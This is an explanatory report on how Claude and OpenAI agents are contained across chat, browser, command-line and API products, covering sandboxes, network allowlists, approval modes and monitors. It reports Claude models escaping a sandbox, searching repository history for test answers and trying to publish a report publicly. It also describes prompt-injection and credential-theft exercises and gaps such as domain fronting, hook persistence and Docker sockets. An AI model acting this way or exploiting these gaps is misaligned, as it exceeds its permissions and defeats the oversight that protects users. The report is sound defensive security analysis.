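# Keeping containment consistent when one AI model runs in chat, browser, command-line and API products

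## What surrounds the same model in chat, browser, command line and API

Containment means technical limits on what an AI agent can do, whatever it tries to do. These limits vary between products, even when the products run the same model. Anthropic offers its Claude models in a chat app, an extension for the Chrome browser, Claude Code (a command-line tool for programmers) and a programming interface, or API, on which other companies build their own software. OpenAI sells its GPT models in a similar range of forms, including a coding agent, Codex. Each product or interface through which people use a model is called a surface. Surfaces differ in which files the model can access, where data can go and when a person must approve an action, so they also differ in how much harm a mistake can do.

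### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, "the model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, giving each tool's name and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model includes a structured request in its reply, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the path of a file. The program carries out the operation and sends the result back as more text. The model then replies again, perhaps with another request, and the loop continues until a reply contains no request. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never the code behind it.

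The program that runs this loop is called the harness. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs the model's actions and returns the results. A model and its harness together make an agent, which Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes as "a model plus everything around it that lets it act". So a model can request that a folder be deleted, but whether that happens depends on the harness and the machine it runs on.

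Developers can limit an agent in several places, including tool permissions, which set whether the agent may use a given tool freely, only after approval, or not at all. Many tools come from connectors, which let an agent read from or act in an outside service. Developers often build connectors on a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's list of tools for Claude's Gmail connector includes ones to search threads, send a message and move a thread to the trash. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read start at "Always allow", and those that write or delete start at "Needs approval".

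A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can use, and it applies to every command the agent runs inside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. The boundary includes limits on network egress, the traffic that leaves the environment. A common way to control egress is an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks the rest.

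### One task on four surfaces

Suppose the owner of a small firm has a folder of forty supplier invoices and wants Claude to summarise what the firm owes and email the result to the bookkeeper. The settings below are the defaults as of late 2026, and Anthropic changes them often.

In the chat app, the owner uploads the invoices or lets the Google Drive connector fetch them. If Claude writes code to add up the totals, that code runs in a container, a walled-off environment on Anthropic's servers whose files last only for the session. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account, nothing runs on the owner's computer, so Claude can't reach the rest of the owner's disk. With the connectors on, however, Claude can search the connected Gmail and Drive. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that this access is limited to what the owner's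 own Google account can open.

On individual plans, the container's network access is limited to installing software packages from approved sources. But the email leaves through the Gmail connector, and Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that connector traffic stays possible whatever the egress setting. An administrator who switches egress off therefore blocks the container's network access, but email can still leave while Gmail is connected.

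The default for who approves the email changed within a few months. When Anthropic added email sending in August 2026, Claude asked the user before each message by default, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start new sessions in Auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. The summary can now reach the bookkeeper without anyone clicking "send", unless the check flags the message or the owner's organisation requires approval.

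The browser agent, Claude in Chrome, does the same job by reading pages, clicking and typing in the owner's browser. The invoices might be in an open Drive tab or on a supplier's billing site, and the agent sends the email through the webmail page. It needs no connector because the browser is already signed in. The agent can therefore potentially reach every site where the owner is logged in, and it can send out any information it can type into a page. The limits are mostly rules about sites and actions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, the extension blocks some categories of site and asks before opening financial ones. Company administrators can add their own allowlists and blocklists.

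Approval in the browser depends on the mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, an automatic one (the default in the newer side panel) and one that skips all approvals. In every mode, the agent is prohibited from making purchases or permanently deleting files, and it needs explicit permission before entering "potentially sensitive information" into a website. The guide does not define that phrase, so it is hard to predict whether the agent would ask before entering a list of supplier balances.

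Claude Code runs on the owner's computer. The owner opens a terminal in the invoice folder and types the request, and the agent reads the files directly. By default, a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. The operating-system sandbox is a separate feature that the user has to turn on. Without it, an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, according to Anthropic's security documentation for the tool. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns the university's staff that, by default, the tool can reach protected university data and authentication keys stored on the machine. With the sandbox on, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, and each new network destination needs approval from the user or the classifier (Anthropic describes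 both cases).

A terminal has no mailbox, so to send the summary Claude Code would need a connector, a mail program on the computer, or a mail service password saved on the disk. The saved password is awkward because the owner may have forgotten it is there.

On the API, the owner may never see Claude. Suppose the owner subscribes to a bookkeeping app built on Claude. When the model's reply contains a request to send an email, the app maker's code sends it from the app maker's servers, using the app maker's credentials. Those credentials might give access to one customer's invoices or every customer's. A few tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers instead. The tool loop in Anthropic's guide has no approval step, so one exists only if the developer writes it. Developers can also build on the Agent SDK, a kit that lets other programs use the machinery of Claude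 Code. Those runs start in manual mode, where the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided for it.

| Surface | Where code runs | Files and accounts in reach | What can leave over the network | Who approves the email by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app (claude.ai) | Container on Anthropic's servers | Uploaded files; connected Gmail and Drive | Traffic to approved package sources (individual plans); anything the connectors carry | Automated check on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user in manual mode |
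| Browser agent (Claude in Chrome) | The user's browser | Sites where the user is signed in, except blocked ones | Anything the agent can enter into a permitted page | Automated check in the newer side panel; the user for "potentially sensitive" entries |
| Command line (Claude Code, sandbox off) | The user's computer | Whatever the user's account can open | Traffic to anywhere the computer can connect | Automated check |
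| API application | The developer's servers, apart from a few tools | Whatever the developer connects | Whatever the developer's network allows | Nobody, unless the developer adds a step |

A product's name is not always enough to identify which row applies. A Claude Code session opened in a web page may run in an isolated virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. With the tool's Remote Control feature, the web page instead connects to a process on the programmer's own computer, with no virtual machine or sandbox involved.

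### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's May 2026 account divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and what security engineers call the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing as models become more capable and users give them more access. For the invoice task, the blast radius in the chat app includes the connected mailbox and Drive. In an unsandboxed terminal, it includes the owner's files and any passwords among them.

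One of the three sources of harm in the same account is user misuse, which includes carelessness as well as malice. A careless user might run a destructive command without understanding it or tell the agent to get around an annoying check. An owner who says "tidy up the folder afterwards" and loses the original invoices would also fall into this category.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It does not expect the problem simply to fade as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In an internal incident similar to the invoice case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing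 site instead. The automated check Anthropic uses in Claude Code stopped it.

Outside attackers are the third source. They can attack the harness like any other software, or they can use prompt injection, which places instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Invoices work well for this because anyone can send one. A line of white text on a white page might tell the agent to search the mailbox for bank statements and forward them. The harm this could do depends on which row of the table applies. In the bookkeeping app, it might expose other customers' records.

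These sources can combine in a single event. In February 2026, during an authorised exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt's routine-looking setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

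### Containment, training and monitoring

That exercise also shows how containment differs from good model behaviour. Training and the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message (the system prompt) change what a model tends to do, and the effect can be large. The Decoder, a news site, reported that prompt injection failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser test scenarios, and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. But these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can try repeatedly. In the February exercise, the model's defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the upload, through a network rule that blocked it whatever its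 purpose or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach. Such limits work the same way whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.

Monitoring means watching what an agent does, live or through its logs. It can help people notice and stop trouble, but it does not by itself limit what the agent can reach. It can also miss an attack completely. Anthropic's engineers write that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. For example, the owner's log would record that Claude sent an email through Gmail, which is what the owner had asked for. Containment can also interfere with monitoring. Anthropic's desktop product for office work, Claude Cowork, launched inside a virtual machine, and corporate customers found that this isolation kept their security software from monitoring activity inside it.

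The automated check in Auto mode is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to count it as a form of approval than as containment. It watches each action and can block it, but a second model, instead of a person, judges what to block. In May 2026, Anthropic put the share of overeager actions that got past the check in Claude Code at about 17%. Sandboxes have holes too, and some of Anthropic's own limits have failed, but a sandbox's limits don't depend on judging what a command is for.

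These differences make safety tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that developers evaluating an agent are evaluating "the harness and the model working together", so a change to either can affect the result. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Permission settings also matter. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review on and 19.03% of the time in its Full Access mode. Because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and paid for the test, there is reason for caution in using it to compare the two companies' models, but less reason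 when comparing the same model under different settings.

A good safety record in the chat app comes from one model running in one harness with one set of limits. The command-line product runs the same model, perhaps with many of the same habits, but without the container on Anthropic's servers. It is therefore unclear how well safety in one product predicts safety in another.

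## Where each product runs the model's code

Claude and the GPT models run on cloud servers in every product, but the code they ask to execute may run elsewhere. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex manages a conversation between the user and a model in the cloud, but runs commands on the user's own laptop. He adds that these commands can by default do everything the user can do. A sandbox has to remove some of those permissions.

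Isolation methods restrict a program at the boundary between it and the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or connect to the network, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. An isolation method can give the kernel stricter rules for certain programs, put a substitute kernel in front of the real one, or run the programs in a virtual computer with its own kernel. Containment also depends on how much of the agent runs behind this barrier, because in several products only part of it does.

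### Temporary containers on the developer's servers

When Claude writes a script in the chat app to add up invoices, Anthropic runs the script in a container, which gives it its own file system and list of running processes. But ordinary containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program in one container break into another.

Anthropic therefore uses gVisor. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that gVisor intercepts all of a container's system calls and handles them in a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. A malicious script would have to break out of gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel. Within the container, the script can reach the uploaded invoices and anything the session has created.

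This arrangement mostly protects Anthropic and its other customers, since no code runs on the user's machine. Anthropic reports that before launch it mainly did traditional security engineering, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. It concentrated its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because attackers had been testing gVisor for years. Later experience supports that choice, since gVisor and the other established isolation tools have held up across Anthropic's products, while a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed.

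OpenAI also uses containers on its own infrastructure for Codex cloud, the remote version of its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each run has two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install software and can access any secrets the user has configured, such as a password for a private package source. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. An attacker who takes over the agent through a prompt injection would not find those secrets, but any password saved in the code would still be there.

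Claude Code can also run remotely, in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. A proxy outside the machine holds the user's token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and gives the session credentials with narrower access. An organisation can instead route these sessions to its own computers, and is then responsible for isolation, network control and the code-hosting credentials. Cloud sessions can therefore have quite different limits depending on who runs the computers.

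### Operating-system sandboxes on the user's machine

A coding agent often needs the programmer's files and installed tools, which a remote container doesn't have. Codex and Claude Code can instead have the operating system launch each command with fewer rights than the user has. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

On a Mac, both tools use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. The harness prepares a profile listing what the command may do and starts the command under it. macOS then enforces the profile on every file or network operation, whatever the model intended.

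Sandboxing on Linux takes more than one tool, and Codex combines bubblewrap and seccomp by default. Bubblewrap starts a command inside namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of some system resource. The file-system namespace makes most folders read-only for the command, and the network namespace gives it no direct connection to the outside. Seccomp filters the system calls a program can make. This setup is fairly new. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux version that used Landlock, another kernel feature, to limit file access.

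Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Access to a socket can let a command bypass the rest of the sandbox. For example, a command that can reach the socket of Docker, a common program for running containers, can use Docker to do things on the host that the command could not do itself. Anthropic warns that allowing this socket effectively grants access to the whole host.

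The companies' tools differ most on Windows, which has no built-in equivalent that suits a coding agent. Before OpenAI built its own, Wiesen writes, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but rejected it because Codex has to work with the user's real files and tools, and because Home editions of Windows don't include it. OpenAI's first prototype limited where commands could write, but it restricted network access only through settings that programs could ignore. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic. Someone with administrator rights has to set this up.

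Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so Anthropic directs users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Google's Gemini CLI has a native sandbox, which marks the folders it needs to write to as "low integrity". OpenAI considered and rejected the same mechanism because the label also lets other low-integrity programs write to those folders. Google warns that the labels stay on the files after the session ends.

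By default, a sandboxed command in Codex or Claude Code can write to only a few folders but can read almost the entire computer. It could therefore still read the forgotten mail password in the invoice example. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to name each one. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the keys it reads, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

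Some files stay read-only even inside the working folder. Codex protects its own settings and the entire `.git` folder, which stores a project's version history. Claude Code protects its settings, the terminal's startup files, and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Without this protection, a sandboxed command could write instructions that another program later carries out outside the sandbox.

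### What Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. The harness's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Connectors that run on the user's computer (local MCP servers) and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, also run outside the sandbox and have the user's full access.

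This split can easily mislead someone writing the settings. If the owner of the invoices adds the file with the mail password to the sandbox's list of unreadable files, shell commands can no longer open it, but Claude's built-in Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the file is better, because Claude Code applies such rules to the Read tool and also copies them into the sandbox's configuration.

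Hooks have already caused vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file containing a hook to a shared code repository. When a programmer downloaded the repository and opened it in Claude Code, the hook ran before the tool asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files. Turning on the shell sandbox would not have helped, since hooks run outside it.

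To put everything behind one barrier, the user has to isolate the whole harness. They can run Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, or start it through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that wraps an entire program in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Even under the runtime, Claude Code needs to write to its configuration folder, so a session could add a hook there that runs without any sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic recommends blocking writes to the relevant files, but the user has to add that rule.

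OpenAI's sandbox has a wider scope, which OpenAI describes as covering Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it launches. For actions that connectors take in outside services, Codex relies on approvals instead.

### Defaults and failures

Codex turns on its sandbox by default. It recommends letting the agent write to the folder if the folder is under version control. For other folders, which would probably include the one holding the owner's invoices, it recommends read-only mode. Zed, which makes a code editor, now also sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default.

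Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. An organisation can require the sandbox for all its developers.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* states that Gemini CLI's sandbox is also off by default. On a Mac, the standard profile for the Seatbelt version allows writing only in the project folder but leaves reading and network access largely unrestricted. Users can also choose stricter profiles or run the sandbox in a container, with or without gVisor. Another option isolates individual tools, and Google's *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* lists it as off by default.

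In June 2026 Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual users and directed them to a successor, Antigravity CLI, though Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* says it remains available to business customers and holders of paid API keys. The successor's default is no stricter. The settings shown in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* have the sandbox off, and the tool asks before running commands the user hasn't already approved.

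| | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | Yes | No | No, except in "YOLO" mode |
| What it covers when on | Commands and built-in file operations | Shell commands only | The whole tool |
| What a command can read | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can | Most files (standard Mac profile) |
| Where a command can write | Working folder and temporary folders | Working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | Project folder |
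| Network access | Off | New destinations need approval | Open (standard Mac profile) |
| Native Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox | No sandbox | Sandbox based on integrity labels |

Codex and Gemini CLI both have a `--yolo` option that stops the tool from asking for approval, but in Gemini CLI it also turns the sandbox on by default, while in Codex it removes the sandbox. Claude Code's nearest equivalent, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes the approval prompts. Anthropic advises users to run it only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, but Claude Code doesn't require a container.

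A sandbox that is switched on can also fail to start, for example because a Linux user hasn't installed bubblewrap. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox, which security engineers call failing open. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described a warning when this happens, but the current version doesn't, so users may not notice. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents Claude Code from starting without the sandbox, which is safer for any organisation that relies on it. The organisation would then need another arrangement for its Windows machines, where Claude Code wouldn't start.

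If Codex can't find bubblewrap, it displays a warning and uses a bundled copy. It also displays a warning if that copy can't create the namespaces it needs. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the sandbox whether commands then run unprotected. For people who run Codex inside a Docker container where the sandbox won't work, OpenAI recommends securing the container and then turning off the inner sandbox. It warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

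Claude Code also lets individual commands run outside a working sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside, and whether it may depends on the approval settings. A rule that allows a command also approves running it outside the sandbox, which users may not expect if they wrote the rule months earlier to avoid repeated prompts. Administrators can switch these retries off.

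Users can also permanently exempt a command from the sandbox, which may give Claude more access than they expect. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a programmer might exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project folder. Claude can edit that file from inside the sandbox, so it could add instructions that Docker would then run outside the sandbox.

### Cowork's virtual machine and its move to the cloud

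Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, who are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command well enough to approve it. Cowork therefore began with a stronger barrier, a virtual machine on the user's computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, file system and processes. The software that runs it, called a hypervisor, controls what the virtual machine can reach on the host, the user's real computer.

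If the owner had given the invoice folder to the original Cowork, the product would have started a small Linux virtual machine using the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows. Only the invoice folder and Claude's settings folder would have been visible inside it, and the owner's passwords would have stayed in the host's keychain. Cowork can also share a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletion, which would prevent Claude from deleting the original invoices while tidying the folder.

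In the original Cowork, the agent loop, which is the core of the harness, also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it. A persuasive prompt injection, or a tired user clicking "approve", can get that process to run a command unprotected. No component of the original Cowork could make such an exception. An attacker who took complete control of the agent could damage only the shared folder, unless the user had added connectors.

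The design was fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent loop failed too, and Claude couldn't help the user find out what had gone wrong. The design also depended on the cloud. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026), a user's account of a crash, explains that losing the connection to the model mid-task could leave the system in an inconsistent state.

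Anthropic responded by moving the agent loop onto the host and leaving only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and could break when it was updated, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats connectors like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

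Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That seems right for scripts and shell commands, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent in a local session reads and writes files, fetches web pages and runs local connectors directly on the user's device. A permission system within the application limits the agent to folders the user has connected. A bug in that system could expose the rest of the disk, which the hypervisor isolated from the agent in the original design.

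The result resembles Claude Code with its sandbox on, where commands run behind a barrier and the built-in tools run outside it. But Cowork handles a failed barrier more safely. If the virtual machine can't start, file and web tools continue to work, while shell commands stop with the message "workspace unavailable" instead of running on the host.

Few new Cowork tasks now use this local arrangement. Anthropic began offering cloud sessions to Max subscribers on 7 July 2026, according to Collab365's *Claude Cowork now runs on web and phone with remote sessions* (2026). Since 6 October, all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that these users have no setting to run new tasks locally, although they can finish tasks they had already started on their computers. Cloud sessions are also the default for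 organisations, but those with an existing desktop deployment can turn them off and keep running Cowork locally.

In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code run together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends, and the credentials for connectors never enter it. The original Cowork also kept the whole loop behind one barrier, but on the user's computer.

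The agent can still reach the user's machine through the Claude desktop app, but only in folders the user has connected and only while the app is open. When the agent needs an invoice, it copies the file to Anthropic's servers, which may matter to an owner who chose Cowork to keep files on their own computer. If the user also lets Claude operate the computer's screen, its clicks and typing affect the real desktop, and the cloud sandbox does little to limit their effects.

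Anthropic advises people who want new tasks to run only on their own computer to use Claude Code in the desktop app. Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default, so someone who follows this advice may go from a virtual machine to no isolation at all unless they change the settings. Anthropic is also merging chat and Cowork on its individual plans. Claude decides whether a request needs a quick answer or a longer task, so the user no longer has to choose a product first.

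### What API customers have to build

Most tools in an application built on the API run on the app maker's servers, so they have no sandbox unless the maker creates one. For example, a bookkeeping app might give Claude a tool called `find_invoices`, which takes a customer number and looks up that customer's invoices in the app's database. Anthropic can't isolate the tool's code because the app's maker runs it.

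Anthropic is responsible for isolating only the few tools it hosts, such as code execution, and even for those, the app's maker decides which data to send. An app can use both hosted tools and its own in one task, and its users would have no obvious way to tell which it was using.

A sandbox isn't always the right protection for a tool that the customer runs. Suppose an instruction hidden in one firm's invoice causes Claude to call `find_invoices` with another firm's customer number. Putting the function in a container wouldn't help, because the function needs the database to work. It would be better for the app to take the customer number from the signed-in user's account, and never from the model, so that the app would not look up another firm's records even if Claude requested them.

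Isolation matters more when the app lets Claude run shell commands or code on the developer's server. Without a sandbox, the commands and code have all the rights of the account that runs the app. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* encourages people who build their own agents to use Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, which can also enclose Claude Code or a single connector. The runtime blocks network access and most file writes until the developer allows more.

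The runtime is still in beta and has gaps. On Linux, it lists the sensitive files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect a code repository that the agent downloads later. A developer can use an ordinary container instead, but Anthropic advises checking which folders the agent can change, which credentials it can reach, and what the container's network rules allow.

Customers can also pay Anthropic to do more of this work. MCP.Directory's *Claude Cowork, Managed Agents, and Claude Design 2026* describes Managed Agents, a service Anthropic launched in April 2026. The customer defines an agent's behaviour and tools, and the platform handles sandboxing and credentials. The bookkeeping app's maker would no longer have to build a container, but it would still have to decide whether the agent needs access to every customer's invoices.

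## What an agent can reach over the network

Sandboxed commands in Codex and Claude Code can read most files on the user's computer. In the invoice example, a network limit may therefore be the only thing that stops a hijacked agent from sending out the forgotten mail password.

Network limits are only reliable if the agent's file access is limited as well. Claude Code has a setting that turns off the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits, for people who care more about where commands connect than about what they write. Anthropic warns that a command could then change a file that later runs with the user's full rights, such as a terminal's startup file. Any lines the command added would run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened a terminal, and the network limits wouldn't apply to them.

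### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

A proxy is a program that makes connections for other programs. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. To download a Python package, a command requests a connection to `pypi.org` from the proxy. The proxy checks that name against its lists of allowed and blocked domains, then connects or refuses.

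Commands find the proxy through environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. A program can ignore them, which was the weakness of OpenAI's first Windows prototype. In Claude Code, a program that ignores them can't reach the network, because the proxy is the only way out. This also stops some harmless programs from working. Most database drivers, for example, don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted host, and a user who needs one has to run it outside the sandbox.

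The proxy also checks which numerical address a permitted name points to, because the domain's owner sets that address and could choose the user's own machine or the internal service that gives cloud computers their credentials. Claude Code now refuses these addresses, but before version 2.1.284 it connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. It still connects to private addresses inside a company's network if the name is on the list. Codex's proxy blocks those too unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls Codex's check "best-effort" and recommends further controls at a lower level for anyone who expects attackers to tamper with the system that translates names into addresses.

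A bigger weakness is that the proxy checks the site's name but not what the command sends there. Most web traffic is encrypted, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload of the invoice folder to the same site. It also relies on the name the program supplies, so a program can name a permitted host and reach a different one that shares its infrastructure, a technique known as domain fronting. Anthropic suggests that organisations worried about this run their own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic. Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts then stop applying to traffic that goes through that proxy, so the organisation has to do all the filtering itself.

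Claude Code's allowlist starts empty and grows with use. If a user approves a new host and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for its page-fetching tool. Any rule of that kind also lets shell commands reach the host, so a user who gave Claude standing permission to read pages on a site has also let scripts send data there.

In the mode that skips approvals, sandboxed commands can reach any host the user hasn't explicitly forbidden, unless the user or an administrator has turned on a strict allowlist. Someone who turns on the sandbox because they have turned off approvals may therefore get limits on file access but not on network access.

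### Defaults in each product

| Where the commands run | Network access by default |
|---|---|
| claude.ai, individual plans | Package sources, GitHub and two Anthropic addresses |
| claude.ai, Enterprise plan | None |
| Claude Code, sandbox off | Anything the computer can reach |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | No hosts until the user or the classifier approves them |
| Claude Code, cloud sessions | Package sources and other hosts on Anthropic's list |
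| Codex CLI | None |
| Codex cloud | Full access during setup, none once the agent starts |
| Anthropic API, code execution tool | None |
| Anthropic API, Managed Agents | Unrestricted, apart from a safety blocklist |
| OpenAI API, shell tool | None |
| OpenAI API, Agents API sandbox | Unrestricted |

Codex cloud's two phases keep the user's secrets and the network away from the agent. A malicious package could still access both, because its installation script could run during setup, when both are available.

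Users can open the network for the agent phase as well. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists options including an empty allowlist, unrestricted access, and a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers often need, such as GitHub, GitLab and google.com. Users can also limit the agent to web requests meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to read a page can still carry a little data in the address.

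On the command line, Codex has two switches that are easy to confuse. One gives commands network access, and the other starts the proxy that enforces a domain list. The network stays closed if only the proxy is on. If a programmer turns on only network access to install a package, commands can connect to anything, even if the programmer has written a domain list for the proxy. When both switches are on and no domains are listed, Codex allows no outside destinations.

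Claude Code restricts network access more in cloud sessions than in ordinary local ones. The default cloud setting, "Trusted", allows only package registries and other domains on a standard list. Local sessions with the sandbox off have no such limit.

In claude.ai, default network access depends on the plan. On individual plans, Claude's container can reach a short list of sites chosen by Anthropic: the main package sources for several programming languages and for Ubuntu Linux, GitHub, and two of Anthropic's own addresses. New Enterprise organisations start with no network access. For Team plans, one Anthropic help article first describes network access as disabled by default and later as open to package sources, so it is safer for Team owners to check the setting than to rely on the default. The widest option opens every domain except those that Anthropic blocks for legal reasons.

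The APIs vary most, and each company sells both a closed and an open environment. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with no internet access, where Claude can use only the libraries already installed. But in Managed Agents, the service that runs agents for customers, environments created through the API default to unrestricted networking, while those created in Claude Studio default to a limited mode, according to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*. Anthropic advises customers to use the limited mode unless the agent must reach sites they can't list in advance, so developers who follow that advice usually have to change the API's default.

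OpenAI's shell tool also starts with no network access. To enable it, according to OpenAI's *Shell*, an administrator must first approve a list of domains for the organisation, and the developer must then name the domains each container may use. A request that includes a domain outside the organisation's list fails. The sandbox in OpenAI's newer Agents API permits all outbound traffic unless the developer changes the setting or inherits a stricter template. Its restricted mode accepts up to 100 exact host names and no wildcards. OpenAI's sample program for that sandbox, which adds up a column of numbers, disables the network.

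The bookkeeping app's maker could switch from the shell tool to the Agents API, keeping the same model and supplier, and go from a closed network to an open one without choosing to. Connectors that run inside the Agents API's sandbox would also make the network harder to close again, because they currently need unrestricted access.

### Search and page fetching

An egress setting limits only the traffic that passes through it, and an agent's web search often takes another route. Codex, for example, can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, the results come from a cached index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. In live mode, Codex fetches current pages.

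OpenAI says it uses the cache to reduce exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages, though it tells users to keep treating the results as untrusted. The cache probably also makes it harder to leak data. A live fetch sends a request to the site, and a hijacked agent could put stolen data in the address it requests. If the result comes from the cache, the site's owner doesn't receive that request.

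Users can turn on live search with a single option or disable search altogether. The full-access flag, `--yolo`, removes the sandbox and approvals and makes live search the default instead of cached search. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that the company's own staff can't override, which allow only cached search and sandboxed modes.

Claude's egress settings control the container's network access. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, they don't apply to web search, web fetch, connectors or Claude in Chrome. An attacker could trick Claude into sending data to an outside server. Anthropic writes that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely", which is true for the container. An organisation that wants no outside traffic has to deal with each of the other routes separately.

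Web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers and can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to invent an address with company data in it. Changes to the egress settings take effect only in new sessions, so if an administrator tightens them during an incident, the session that caused the alarm keeps its old settings.

Claude Code's page-fetching tool runs outside the shell sandbox, so the sandbox's domain list, even a strict one, doesn't restrict it. An owner who allows only the accounting firm's site in the sandbox settings stops scripts from connecting elsewhere, but doesn't stop Claude from fetching other pages.

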